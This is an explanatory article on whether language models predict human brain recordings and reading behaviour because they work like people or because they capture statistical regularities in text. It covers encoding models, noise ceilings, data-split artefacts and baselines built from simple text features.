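# Do language models match human brain and behaviour data because they work like people, or because they capture regularities in text?

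## What does it mean to say that a language model matches human data, and what is the rival explanation?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or a missing word, in a text. Companies developed these models for practical uses such as translation and chatbots, but since the late 2010s psychologists and neuroscientists have also used them to study people. They use numbers computed inside a model to predict human responses to the same words, such as blood flow in a listener's brain or the time a reader spends on each word. These predictions are usually better than those of earlier models, but researchers disagree about what this success means. One explanation is that language models work in ways that resemble the human mind. The rival explanation is that text contains many regularities that affect human responses, and a model that predicts text well captures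 the same regularities, whether or not it works like a mind.

### How a language model represents words

Before training, engineers cut a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then goes through the text, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. After these predictions, its weights (the millions or billions of numbers that set the strengths of its internal connections) are automatically adjusted so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which much of the brain research still relies on, can use up to 1,024 preceding tokens to make a prediction. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 on the transcript of a radio story. In a passage about a man who throws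 down cookies in front of his camera to entice some animals, the model gave the actual next word, "monkeys", a probability of 0.82.

Researchers often convert such probabilities into surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually appeared. With base-2 logarithms, "monkeys" has a surprisal of about 0.3 bits here, while a word with a probability of one in a hundred has about 6.6 bits.

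Some models, such as Google's BERT, learn instead by filling in a missing word from the words on both sides of it. Chatbot developers usually follow this first stage, called pretraining, with further training on people's preferences between answers, as Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) describe in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. No one writes rules of grammar into any of these networks, so whatever grammar they have, they learned from text.

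A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The small version of GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per token. Embeddings are older than today's language models. *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language* (2024) starts from the observation that words with related meanings tend to appear near the same other words, so a table of which words occur together already holds a good deal of information about meaning. GloVe, a method from 2014, condenses such a table into one static embedding for each word, so "bank" has the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. GPT-2's embeddings are contextual. They pass through a series of processing stages, called layers, and each layer adds more information from the preceding words, so "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "savings".

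### What researchers compare with the models

Most of the brain data come from four recording methods. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It locates these changes to within a few millimetres, but they lag the activity by seconds, so a single image may cover several words. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that large groups of neurons produce, from outside the head and millisecond by millisecond. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the corresponding voltages through electrodes on the scalp, with equally good timing, but it locates activity poorly. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes that surgeons have placed on the surface of the brain, almost always in patients with epilepsy. It is precise in both time and place, but the data come from only a handful of people.

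The usual comparison uses an encoding model. Researchers present the same text to people and to the language model, extract the model's embeddings, and fit a regression, usually linear, that predicts the recorded signal from those embeddings. They then test the regression on recordings left out of the fitting, and better predictions give a higher brain score. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) used this method with 102 people, each of whom spent two hours in fMRI and MEG with 400 isolated sentences. Goldstein and colleagues used ECoG recordings from nine patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast.

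Models can also be compared with human behaviour. People take longer to read words that are less predictable, so a model's surprisal can be used to predict reading time. Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 rated how moral hundreds of acts were, such as yelling at a waiter, and came close to human ratings. Models can also make errors similar to people's. The probabilities a person gives to an event and its opposite should add up to one, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that both people's and GPT-4's estimates systematically fail related tests of coherence. The best-known case for choices is Centaur, a language model trained further on more than 10 million responses from 160 psychology studies, which then closely predicted responses in experiments outside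 its training data.

In all these cases, "match" means that one set of numbers predicts another. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) reserves the word "alignment" for a relation that, among other things, survives controls for simpler features and depends on a specific mechanism in the model. Much of the earlier literature uses "alignment" for the brain score itself, which makes it easy to treat a prediction as a finding about how brains work.

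### Two explanations of the same success

The shared-mechanism explanation is that a language model predicts human data because it represents or computes something in the way people do. Schrimpf and colleagues made an influential early case for it in 2021, after comparing 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. The models that best predicted the next word also best predicted the recordings, and the team took this as evidence that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the human brain". Goldstein and colleagues later named three principles that the brain and the models share. Both predict the next word before it arrives, register surprise by comparing the prediction with the actual word, and represent words in a way that depends on context. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025) extends the parallel to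 the order of processing. In Broca's area, a language region in the frontal lobe, successive layers of models such as GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 corresponded to successively later moments in the brain's response to a word.

The regularity-capture explanation attributes the same scores to statistical regularities that the model has learned and that also shape the human data. A model can therefore predict the data without carrying out the same processes as people. *Linguistics and human brain* (2026), a review of the field, refers to "statistical shortcuts". For example, brain activity that reflects the parsing of a sentence may be predictable from which words occur in it. A model that encodes those words would then score well whether or not it parses the sentence.

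*Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (Oota, Çelik and colleagues, 2023) used fMRI recordings of six people listening to stories from a radio programme. Language models trained only on written text predicted activity very well in early auditory cortex, a region that processes sound. Mariya Toneva, one of the researchers, explains in The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* that longer written words tend to have more speech sounds, so a model that encodes the number of letters in a word also encodes a fair estimate of how many sounds it has when spoken. Neuroscientists could recognise this match as misleading because they already understood auditory cortex. Toneva warns that in regions whose function is still unclear, a similar correlation could easily be mistaken for a discovery.

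The same argument arises over behavioural data. In 2025 de Varda and colleagues compared people with reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. On seven tasks, the number of tokens in those steps predicted how long people took, and de Varda and colleagues concluded that thinking takes similar effort in both. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, proposed another possible cause. Training data pair harder problems with longer worked solutions, so a model may write more about hard problems because its examples did. When they made the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b write more or less, its accuracy changed little in five of six tasks. This is evidence against using text length to measure necessary effort, at least in this model. It does not show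 where the correlation came from, and Vankov and colleagues offer their training-data explanation only as a possibility.

### Three versions of the regularity-capture explanation

Critics who appeal to statistical regularities mean different things by the term, so a finding that answers one criticism may not answer another.

The most deflationary explanation is that the score is an artefact of the design or the analysis. fMRI signals change slowly, so the recordings for two neighbouring sentences resemble each other partly for reasons unrelated to the sentences. If researchers fit the regression on one and test it on the other, any model that gives neighbours similar embeddings will score well. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used, with a baseline that encoded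 only closeness in time. When neighbouring sentences were divided between fitting and testing, the baseline did as well as GPT-2 XL or better. When whole passages, sentences or stories were held out for the test, the baseline fell to zero and GPT-2 XL kept a lower but still positive score, so the artefact was large but did not explain the whole match. Hadidi and colleagues add that most studies on other datasets had split their data properly.

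Even when the analysis is clean, a second version of the rival explanation remains possible, in which the regression finds structure that the model and the brain both pick up from the stimulus. Because the listener and the model process the same words, features that vary through the text, such as word length and word frequency, can show up in both the brain recording and the model's embeddings. The auditory cortex example fits this version, since letters and sounds are linked in English and a better data split would not remove that link. How much of the match this version explains has to be tested. Oota and colleagues found that in the brain's language regions, most of the match with text models remained after they removed such low-level features.

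It can be hard to separate artefacts from effects of the stimulus. Hadidi and colleagues found that a word's or sentence's position in the material predicted a good part of the brain data, but they could not tell whether the brain represents position itself or responds to content that happens to change with position. According to *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), consistent results across languages cannot by themselves show whether brain and model share computations or share structure in what they represent.

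In the third version, the likeness is real, because people also learn from the statistics of language. After a few minutes of listening, eight-month-old infants can pick made-up words out of an unbroken stream of speech just from which syllables tend to follow which. Mahowald and colleagues think people probably acquire their language through some mixture of statistical learning and innate machinery. If so, a reader who slows down at an unusual word and a model that gave the word a low probability are both showing the effects of past exposure to the language. On this version, the resemblance extends only as far as those statistics do. A typical twelve-year-old has heard at most 100 million words, against the trillions in a large model's training text, so people presumably rely on something else as well. They also speak and read with a very limited working memory. The Nautilus essay points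 out that speakers say "um" when they have begun a sentence and are still planning the rest, whereas a model could learn to put "um" in all the right places without ever being short of time.

These versions of the rival explanation call for different evidence. Testing on whole held-out passages addresses the concern that the match is an artefact, but it does not show whether the regression has found the structure of the stimulus. To test that, researchers must remove the suspected feature from the embeddings, or show that the model matches the human data better than a representation that encodes the stimulus but cannot predict upcoming words. If people and models have both learned from the statistics of language, the model may pass both of these tests. Researchers would then need to look for differences in behaviour that depends on more than word use, such as the effects of limited memory.

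### What "the same mechanism" could mean

The word "mechanism" is ambiguous, and most discussions separate its meanings using three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982). Marr's example is a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. It adds, because the rules we expect a bill to follow define addition. For example, the order of the items makes no difference, and returning an item cancels its price. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers and the steps it follows to add them, such as using Arabic numerals and carrying from right to left. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. The levels constrain one another only loosely. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the cash register using very different hardware, and a machine that works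 in binary reaches the same total by different steps.

The claim that a language model and a person share a mechanism is usually about the algorithmic level. Nobody in this debate thinks that brains and computer chips are physically alike, so the claim is not about the implementation level. A likeness at the computational level is plausible but weak, since any model that predicts words well shares that much with a listener who predicts words. Prediction scores bear only indirectly on whether the algorithms are alike. The Nautilus essay compares a digital clock with an analogue one. Each predicts the other's reading at any hour, and someone who checked only the time might suppose that they had the same mechanism inside.

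Researchers disagree about how much a brain score tells us about the algorithmic level. Marr counted both representations and the steps that transform them as part of that level, so similarity between a model's embeddings and brain responses would be at least partial evidence of similarity at that level. In *Lost in Translation*, Tosato, Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues (2024) assign similarity of representations mainly to the computational level, because two systems can reach similar intermediate results through different operations. They also point out that models with quite different architectures all correlate with brain activity, with no clear agreement on which correlates best. Goldstein and colleagues claim only that brain and model share the three principles, and state that the internal mechanisms by which they process words are not the same.

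Marr urged "extreme caution" in drawing conclusions about algorithms from recordings of neurons. He thought behaviour was a better guide, because different algorithms fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. Ku and colleagues describe such a failure in GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. Counting one by one would not favour 30. Marr had used the same kind of evidence in his work with Tomaso Poggio on how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain did not use their first algorithm and that their second was roughly right, but their theory of what the brain was computing stayed the same.

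## How is the match between a model and the brain measured?

Most claims that language models match the brain rest on a brain score. Researchers have to make choices at nearly every stage of the long analysis behind it, so it helps to follow one analysis from the recording to the score.

### From a recording to a score

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, played a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words to ten patients with ECoG electrodes. For each electrode, they measured signal power between 70 and 200 hertz, which neuroscientists use as a stand-in for the activity of nearby neurons. They measured it in 200-millisecond windows at 161 delays, from two seconds before each word began to two seconds after. This gave each electrode one number per word at each delay.

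With fMRI, the match is measured for each voxel, a small block of brain tissue a few millimetres wide. Because the fMRI response is slow, Caucheteux and King gave the regression five copies of each embedding, delayed by between 2 and 10 seconds, so that the lag could be fitted separately for each voxel.

Researchers save the model's embedding of every word at every layer. If the model splits a word into several tokens, Hong's team averages their embeddings. When one brain measurement covers a whole sentence, researchers must reduce the embeddings of its tokens to one, and they may use the last token's embedding, the average or the sum.

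The next step is the regression. Let X be a table with one row per word and one column per embedding feature, and let Y be a table with one row per word and one column per voxel or electrode. The aim is to find a table of weights, W, such that XW comes close to Y. Ordinary least squares picks the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. It works badly when there are thousands of features and not many more words, because that many weights can reproduce the noise in the recordings along with the signal. Ridge regression adds a penalty to the squared errors, equal to a number λ times the sum of the squared weights. The weights that minimise this total are

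W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If λ is zero, this is ordinary least squares. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero, but some shrink much faster than others. Suppose we describe the embeddings by perpendicular directions, and write d² for the sum of the squared values that the words take along one direction. Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight for that direction by d²/(d² + λ). With λ at 100, a direction with d² = 900 keeps 90% of its weight, while one with d² = 10 keeps about 9%. In effect, the penalty assumes that the directions along which words differ most are the ones that matter for the brain.

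Researchers choose λ by testing different values. Caucheteux and King tried 20 values between 0.001 and 100 million, and for each voxel they kept the one that gave the best predictions on training data left out of the fit.

Hong's team tested the weights by cutting the podcast into ten continuous segments, fitting the regression on nine, and predicting the signal for the tenth. They repeated this until they had tested on every segment. The raw score is the correlation between the predicted and actual signals.

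Raw scores are usually very low. In Caucheteux and King's fMRI data, a middle layer of a trained network reached an average correlation of 0.048 across the brain. Much of what the model fails to predict is noise that no model could predict, so researchers often divide the score by a noise ceiling. Caucheteux and King estimated the ceiling by rerunning the regression, replacing the embeddings with the average brain activity of everyone else who had read the same sentence. This gave 0.060 in fMRI, so the model reached 80% of the ceiling. In MEG, the model scored 0.041, about twice the ceiling of 0.020, probably because other people's recordings contain measurement noise and embeddings do not. A ceiling of this kind therefore estimates how well other people's brain activity predicts one person's, and a model can exceed it.

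### The choices behind the number

The most obvious source of flexibility in the regression is its number of features. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 1,600 features in each layer. In one widely used fMRI experiment, people read 384 sentences, so a regression trained on 80% of them has about 307 sentences from which to set 1,600 weights per voxel. Without a penalty on the weights, it can fit the training data perfectly whatever the features represent, so only its predictions on held-out data are informative. Larger models also tend to have longer embeddings, ranging from 768 to 8,192 features in the set that Hong and colleagues used. To check that this did not drive their results, they reduced every embedding to 50 dimensions. Larger models still scored higher, though all the scores fell considerably.

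The choice of layer can also inflate a model's score. Many studies report only the layer that did best. For each electrode, Hong's team took the highest correlation across all layers and delays, which for an 80-layer model means the best of 12,880. The highest of many noisy correlations tends to overestimate the true one, and models with more layers have more correlations to choose from. Neighbouring layers and delays give similar results, though, so the number of independent correlations is much smaller. The bias is also unlikely to fully explain why scores rose with model size, because they stopped rising at about 7 billion parameters (a model's adjustable weights), although the biggest models had many more layers.

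Researchers also decide which parts of the brain to count. Caucheteux and King averaged over the whole brain, including areas that hardly respond to language. Hong and colleagues kept 160 of 1,339 electrodes, the ones whose activity GloVe embeddings could predict better than chance. They used GloVe to avoid favouring any of the language models they were comparing. Other teams run a separate scan in which people read sentences and lists of nonwords, and keep the voxels that respond more to sentences. Raw scores are not comparable between studies that select electrodes or voxels differently.

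How a sentence is condensed into one embedding can change which model matches brain data better. GPT-2 processes text only from left to right, so its last token reflects the whole sentence, whereas BERT-style models spread information across all the tokens. Hadidi and colleagues compared the two types on one fMRI dataset. The left-to-right models scored significantly higher in 51% of the pairings when the last token was used, but in fewer than 10% when the tokens were averaged or summed.

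A high regression score shows only that a weighted sum of the model's features can recover something about the brain's response. Caucheteux and King define a shared representation in this way, as information that a linear readout can extract. The model may organise that information differently from the brain. In ordinary least squares, for example, replacing every feature with a weighted mixture of all the features leaves the predictions unchanged, as long as the mixing loses no information.

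The main alternative, representational similarity analysis, involves no fitting. Researchers measure how different the brain's responses are for every pair of sentences, then do the same with the model's embeddings. For 384 sentences this gives two lists of 73,536 differences, and the score is the correlation between them. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (Ren, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used this method to compare 23 language models with fMRI recordings. Because there are no weights to adjust, the score does not reflect information that a regression would be needed to extract, and a long embedding has no automatic advantage. The drawback is that the method cannot give irrelevant features less weight, so a model that holds the relevant information among many features with no counterpart in the brain may score poorly. The method also does not predict the response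 of each voxel.

### The study that set the agenda

Before 2021, most studies compared one or a few models with a single set of recordings. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, tested 43 models on three sets. The models included static embeddings such as GloVe, recurrent networks, which read word by word and keep a running summary, and transformers, the design used in GPT-2, BERT and nearly all later language models. The team fitted a regression on 80% of the material and tested it on the other 20%, repeating this five times so that each fifth was held out once. They counted only brain areas that a separate scan or recording had identified as responsive to language, and reported the score of each model's best layer. GPT-2 XL did best overall.

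| Recording | People | Material | Noise ceiling (correlation) | GPT-2 XL's share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | 10 | 627 sentences from short passages, read one sentence at a time | 0.32 | close to 100% |
| ECoG | 5 | 52 eight-word sentences, read one word at a time | 0.17 | close to 100% |
| fMRI | 5 | stories of about five minutes each, heard | 0.20 | 32% |

Earlier models had typically accounted for 30 to 50% of the predictable signal at most, so these results attracted a lot of attention. But with a ceiling of 0.32, even a model with a full score leaves about 90% of the variation in the recordings unpredicted, since the share of variation predicted is the square of the correlation. The ceiling for recordings from single neurons in a monkey's visual cortex is much higher, about 0.82. A low ceiling also magnifies small differences between models. In the ECoG data, a gain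 of 0.01 in raw correlation adds about six percentage points to the score. Schrimpf's team gave most weight to the first dataset because its participants had read each sentence three times, which made the recordings more reliable.

The team then measured how accurately each model predicted the next word in a collection of Wikipedia articles. Across models, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.44 with brain scores. The relationship was significant in both fMRI datasets but not in the ECoG data. Models that were better at other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, did not tend to have higher brain scores. The better next-word predictors were also better at predicting how long 179 people spent on each word of a set of stories, with a correlation of 0.67.

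The contrast with other tasks is important to Schrimpf and colleagues' conclusion about prediction in the brain. If brain scores simply rose with a model's general quality, they should also have risen with its skill at judging grammar. But the 43 models were existing systems that differed in design, size and training text, so a correlation across them cannot isolate the effect of prediction. Schrimpf's team acknowledged part of this problem. Engineers had developed these designs because they were good at predicting words, so even a model trained on something else would inherit features chosen for prediction. Hadidi and colleagues later found that the link between prediction and brain score depended on how Schrimpf's team had split its data.

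Schrimpf's team set the weights of GPT-2 XL to random values and fitted only the final regression to the brain data. The untrained network reached about 51% of the ceiling on average. Among the 43 models, those that scored well untrained tended to score well after training, with a correlation of 0.74. The number of features alone does not explain the untrained network's score, because random embeddings of the same length, with no network to combine them, scored below 15% on average. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the transformer's design might itself resemble something in the brain. They compared the design to what evolution gives a child before it learns a language, and training to the learning itself. They also speculated that a random transformer may produce something like a running average of the words so far, at several time scales, and that this average may capture the gist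 of a text. In that case, the brain and the untrained model could both be reflecting a simple property of the words. That would fit the idea that models capture regularities in text at least as well as the idea that they work like people.

Caucheteux and King, working at the same time, avoided some of the problems of comparing existing systems by training 36 transformer designs on the same Dutch Wikipedia text and saving each network at about 100 points during training. Networks that predicted words more accurately also had higher brain scores, with an average correlation of 0.77 for MEG and 0.57 for fMRI. Middle layers matched the brain best. Untrained networks scored above chance here as well, with a brain score of 0.019 for fMRI.

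The left-to-right networks, however, matched fMRI recordings best when they guessed 32% of words correctly, and matched them significantly less well at their top accuracy of 46%. Caucheteux and King suspected that a network trained only to predict the next word eventually becomes too specialised for that task, while the brain has others to perform.

### Larger models and higher scores

Both of those studies used models that were small even by the standards of 2022. Hong and colleagues tested four families of models, from 82 million to 70 billion parameters, on the podcast recordings. Brain scores rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in parameters. An fMRI study by Antonello, Vaidya and Huth had found the same pattern in 2023. In the podcast data, the rise stopped at about 7 billion parameters, and one model with 66 billion scored lower than smaller ones.

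Bigger models are usually trained on more text, and either change could raise the score. Hong's team therefore compared models in the GPT-Neo family, which were all trained on the same text and range from 125 million to 20 billion parameters. The larger ones predicted brain activity significantly better at about a third of the 160 electrodes. The largest predicted it better than the smallest in four of five language regions, all but the temporal pole, which had only six electrodes, and at most delays, including those before the word began.

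Hong and colleagues think larger models have higher brain scores because they predict text better. They suggest that the scores level off because the largest models improve mainly on rare constructions, and a 5,000-word podcast contains few of these. A regression trained on more of the podcast predicted brain activity better, which fits this idea, but only brain recordings for much longer texts could show whether the scores are limited by the material or by the models.

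Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing in the human brain*, reached a similar result with a different method. They used fMRI recordings of 50 people who read five science articles at their own pace while a camera tracked their eyes. Readers skip ahead and jump back, so they did not look at the words in the order a model processes them. To predict brain activity at the moments when a reader looked back from one word to an earlier one, the team used attention weights instead of embeddings. These weights determine how much each earlier word contributes to a transformer's processing of the current one.

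The fit improved as models grew from 774 million parameters (a version of GPT-2) to 65 billion (the largest LLaMA model from Meta), mainly in the temporal and parietal lobes. The fit to eye movements improved too. One weakness of this design is that larger models compute more parallel sets of attention weights, 64 against 20, which gives the regression more predictors. The team also subtracted the models' tendency to attend to the current and preceding word, because readers' eyes show nothing like it. Going from 13 to 30 billion parameters made little difference with this subtraction and no significant difference without it. The overall effect of size also appeared in a second dataset, in which people listened to a Chinese audiobook.

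Gao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, did not bring models closer to the brain when they compared models of the same size. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) had reported a gain of about 6% in brain scores across 25 models and three datasets, but no similar gain in predicting reading behaviour. The two studies used different recordings and different numbers from inside the models. The 6% gain is hard to rely on because, according to Hadidi and colleagues, the earlier study split neighbouring recordings between fitting and testing, which inflates some models' scores more than others'.

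Surprisal from larger models predicts reading times less well than surprisal from smaller ones, so size does not improve every comparison with people. Gao and colleagues also note that most earlier brain studies relied on GPT-2 or BERT. The largest models in these two scaling studies, at 65 to 70 billion parameters, came out in 2023 and 2024. An encoding analysis needs the model's internal activations, and the companies with the strongest systems do not publish their weights, so researchers use open models that they can run. Those models are far behind the systems that people use in 2026, and these studies do not show whether the brain scores of current systems would be higher, the same or lower.

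## How much of the brain match do simple features of the text explain?

Schrimpf's team reported that GPT-2 XL reached nearly 100% of the noise ceiling on two sets of brain recordings, and that the same network with random weights reached about half. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) tested how much of these scores simple features of the text could reproduce. Using the same recordings, they added features in stages, starting with ones as simple as the number of words in a sentence, and checked at each stage how much more GPT-2 XL explained. They extended the work to more than 40 models in a 2025 preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, which Hadidi and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2026 as *Spurious alignment*.

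Most of the argument concerns one of the three datasets, called Pereira after the first author of the study that produced it. People read passages of three or four sentences while in an fMRI scanner. Each sentence stayed on the screen for four seconds, followed by a four-second gap. The dataset combines two experiments, one with 384 sentences and nine readers, the other with 243 sentences and six readers.

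### Neighbouring sentences leak into the test

Researchers can divide the Pereira data using a contiguous split, which holds out whole passages for the test, or a shuffled split, which randomly assigns individual sentences to a fitting set and a test set. In a shuffled split, the first, third and fourth sentences of a passage may be used for fitting and the second for testing. Schrimpf's team used shuffled splits.

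Neighbouring sentences produce similar fMRI recordings whatever their content, partly because the signal is slow and partly because brain activity unrelated to the task, which makes up a large part of any recording, can last through a whole passage. A regression trained on the recordings for the first, third and fourth sentences of a passage can therefore predict the recording for the second fairly well by guessing a value between theirs. It only needs embeddings that identify the four sentences as belonging together.

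To find out how well a model could do with this alone, Hadidi and colleagues built one that contains no information about language, the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model (OASM). It starts as a table with one row and one column per sentence, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so every sentence is equally unlike every other. They then blurred the ones with a bell-shaped filter that stops at the edge of each passage. With a narrow filter, the second sentence of a four-sentence passage might become (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0) in the passage's four columns, and the third might become (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25), with zeros in all the other columns. These two rows overlap, so the regression treats the sentences as similar, while rows from different passages have no overlap. The filter's width is the only setting to choose. They tried 48 widths and kept the best, because GPT-2 XL's score was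 also the best of 48 layers.

With shuffled splits, OASM matched or beat GPT-2 XL on all three datasets. It accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in the Pereira data, over 50% in the ECoG data, and nearly all of it in the fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. With contiguous splits, GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero, while OASM's fell to zero by design, because the columns for a held-out passage contain only zeros in the training data and the regression can't learn weights for them.

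These results don't show that 80% of the shuffled score was noise. Sentences in one passage share a topic, so a real response to meaning would also make the recordings of neighbouring sentences alike, and OASM benefits from that similarity too. With a shuffled split, similarity due to meaning can't be separated afterwards from similarity due to noise.

The choice of split also changed which layers best matched the brain data. In the Pereira data, GPT-2 XL's early and late layers scored highest with shuffled splits, but its middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones. Across the 48 layers, scores under the two splits were negatively correlated (−0.60 to −0.86, depending on how the team condensed each sentence into one embedding). A study that reported only the best layer could therefore have picked one from the wrong part of the network.

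Hadidi's team then repeated Schrimpf's comparison of models, this time using contiguous splits. Transformers that read from left to right no longer did consistently better than BERT-style models or recurrent networks. Static embeddings scored below every contextual model on every dataset, as in the original study. Better next-word prediction went with higher brain scores only when the comparison included these embeddings. Among contextual models alone, the correlation was not significant in any of the three datasets.

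### Why a network with random weights scores above chance

Schrimpf's team had taken the untrained network's score as a sign that the transformer's design might resemble something in the brain. Feghhi's team tested a simpler explanation. They described each sentence with five numbers, one for its length in words and four to mark whether it came first, second, third or fourth in its passage. These numbers predicted the Pereira recordings better than the untrained GPT-2 XL did, and better than the numbers and the network combined. They accounted for 98.4% of the variance that the untrained network explained in the 384-sentence experiment, and for all of it in the other experiment. Adding the network did not significantly improve the prediction for any voxel.

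An untrained network can still carry information about a sentence's length and its position in a passage. The first layer of GPT-2 XL contains a function that turns random inputs that average zero into outputs that average slightly above zero. Each token therefore contributes a small positive amount, so when researchers add up the embeddings of all the tokens in a sentence, the total grows with the number of tokens. GPT-2 also adds a list of numbers to each token to mark its place in the text. In an untrained network these lists are random, but they are the same for every passage, so sentences that come second in their passages have similar totals.

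Hadidi and colleagues found the same in the other two datasets, using position and word rate, which is the number of words that fall within one brain measurement. For the ECoG recordings, position meant a word's place in its eight-word sentence. For the stories, it was a signal that rises from the start of the story and then levels off. In every dataset, simple features like these accounted for more than 98% of what the untrained network explained. The untrained network's score on these recordings is therefore not evidence that its design is brain-like. Caucheteux and King's untrained networks also scored above chance, but on recordings that Hadidi and colleagues did not reanalyse.

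### What the trained network adds

Length and position explain much less of the trained network's score, so Feghhi's team added three more sets of features. The first was the sum of static embeddings for the sentence's nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The second used different embeddings for different senses of a word, such as "mouse" the animal and "mouse" the computer device. The third represented grammatical structure. For each sentence, the team generated 100 others with the same structure but different content words, ran them through GPT-2 XL and averaged the embeddings, so that the particular meanings largely cancelled out. The team gave each set of features its own penalty in the regression, because using a single penalty tends to give too little weight to small sets such as length and position.

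The table shows the share of the variance explained by the trained GPT-2 XL that each set of text features could account for. Each row adds features to those in the row above.

| Features | 384-sentence experiment | 243-sentence experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| plus static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| plus word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| plus grammatical structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

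Static embeddings make the largest difference after length and position. The ones in the table were averages of a transformer's contextual embeddings, so they might have carried more than the meanings of single words. But when Feghhi's team replaced them with GloVe, the figures were 85.4% and 90.1%. The last two rows cover word senses and grammatical structure, which both depend on context. Together they add fewer than ten percentage points in either experiment.

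These percentages come from comparing three regressions. Let R² be the share of the variation in held-out recordings that a regression predicts. Write S for the simple features and G for GPT-2 XL's embeddings. What GPT-2 XL adds to the simple features is R²(S+G) − R²(S). Dividing this by R²(G) gives the part of GPT-2 XL's own success that the simple features cannot reproduce, and the rest is the overlap:

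overlap = 1 − (R²(S+G) − R²(S)) / R²(G)

In the 384-sentence experiment, with length, position and static embeddings as S, the averages over the nine readers were 0.0362 for both together, 0.0285 for the simple features and 0.0315 for GPT-2 XL alone. This gives

(0.0362 − 0.0285) / 0.0315 ≈ 0.24

so the overlap is about 76%. The table has 81.2% because Feghhi's team worked out the overlap for each reader separately and then averaged the percentages. Group averages of R² give the most weight to the people whose recordings GPT-2 XL predicts best, whereas an average of percentages counts everyone equally. Suppose GPT-2 XL explains 0.06 of the variation in one reader and adds 0.018 to the simple features, which is 30% of its score. In another reader it explains 0.01 and adds 0.0005, which is 5%. The average of the two overlaps is 82.5%, but the overlap calculated from the pooled figures is about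 74%.

The gap between 76% and 81.2% suggests that GPT-2 XL added proportionally more in the readers whose recordings it predicted best, as would be expected if noise in the other recordings hid part of its contribution. The team also capped each reader's overlap at 100%, but a cap can only lower the average, so it cannot explain the higher figure.

These quantities are all small. GPT-2 XL's R² of 0.0315 means that it predicts about 3% of the variation in the recordings, and the dispute is about how much of that 3% simple features of the text explain.

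The measure also favours the simple features, because it attributes to them everything that they and the language model can both predict. In part of the Pereira data, passages tend to present their information in the same order, so a sentence's position is related to the kind of information it contains. In the ECoG data, activity at many electrodes rises from the first word of a sentence to the last, which the researchers who recorded it interpreted as the brain building up the sentence's meaning. A variable that counts words from one to eight predicts this rise very well, but it may do so only because meaning builds up over the same words. A language model would have to share that process with the brain for the match to be interesting.

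In the published study, with contiguous splits, the best simple baseline accounted for over 85% of GPT-2 XL's explained variance in the Pereira data, over 80% in the ECoG data and nearly 100% in the story data. Adding GPT-2 XL significantly improved the prediction in about 3.4% of voxels, 4.7% of electrodes and none of the 60 brain regions in the story data. The nearly 100% figure means little, because GPT-2 XL explained close to none of the variance in the story data. Hadidi and colleagues got similar results with three other models, RoBERTa-Large, RWKV and Llama 3.2.

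### How far the criticism reaches

Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who co-authored the podcast studies by Goldstein's and Hong's teams, responded to the 2025 preprint in *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025). He called the criticism of shuffled splits "unequivocally correct" but was concerned that readers would take it as a verdict on the whole field. He listed groups that had already used contiguous splits or entirely separate test stories, including Caucheteux and King, Alexander Huth's group, Toneva's group and his own collaborators. He also noted that many fMRI studies since 2016 have controlled for word rate and speech sounds in the regression.

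Nastase also objected to the recordings. The three datasets have ten, five and five participants, and two consist of short texts shown a sentence or a word at a time, which is unlike ordinary reading or listening. Such material may give a language model's richer embeddings little to predict, and the on-off rhythm of the display could overpower the response to the language. He noted that Caucheteux and King did find a link between next-word prediction and brain score, with about 100 people in each type of recording. Antonello and Huth found it too, in a few people who each listened to five hours of stories.

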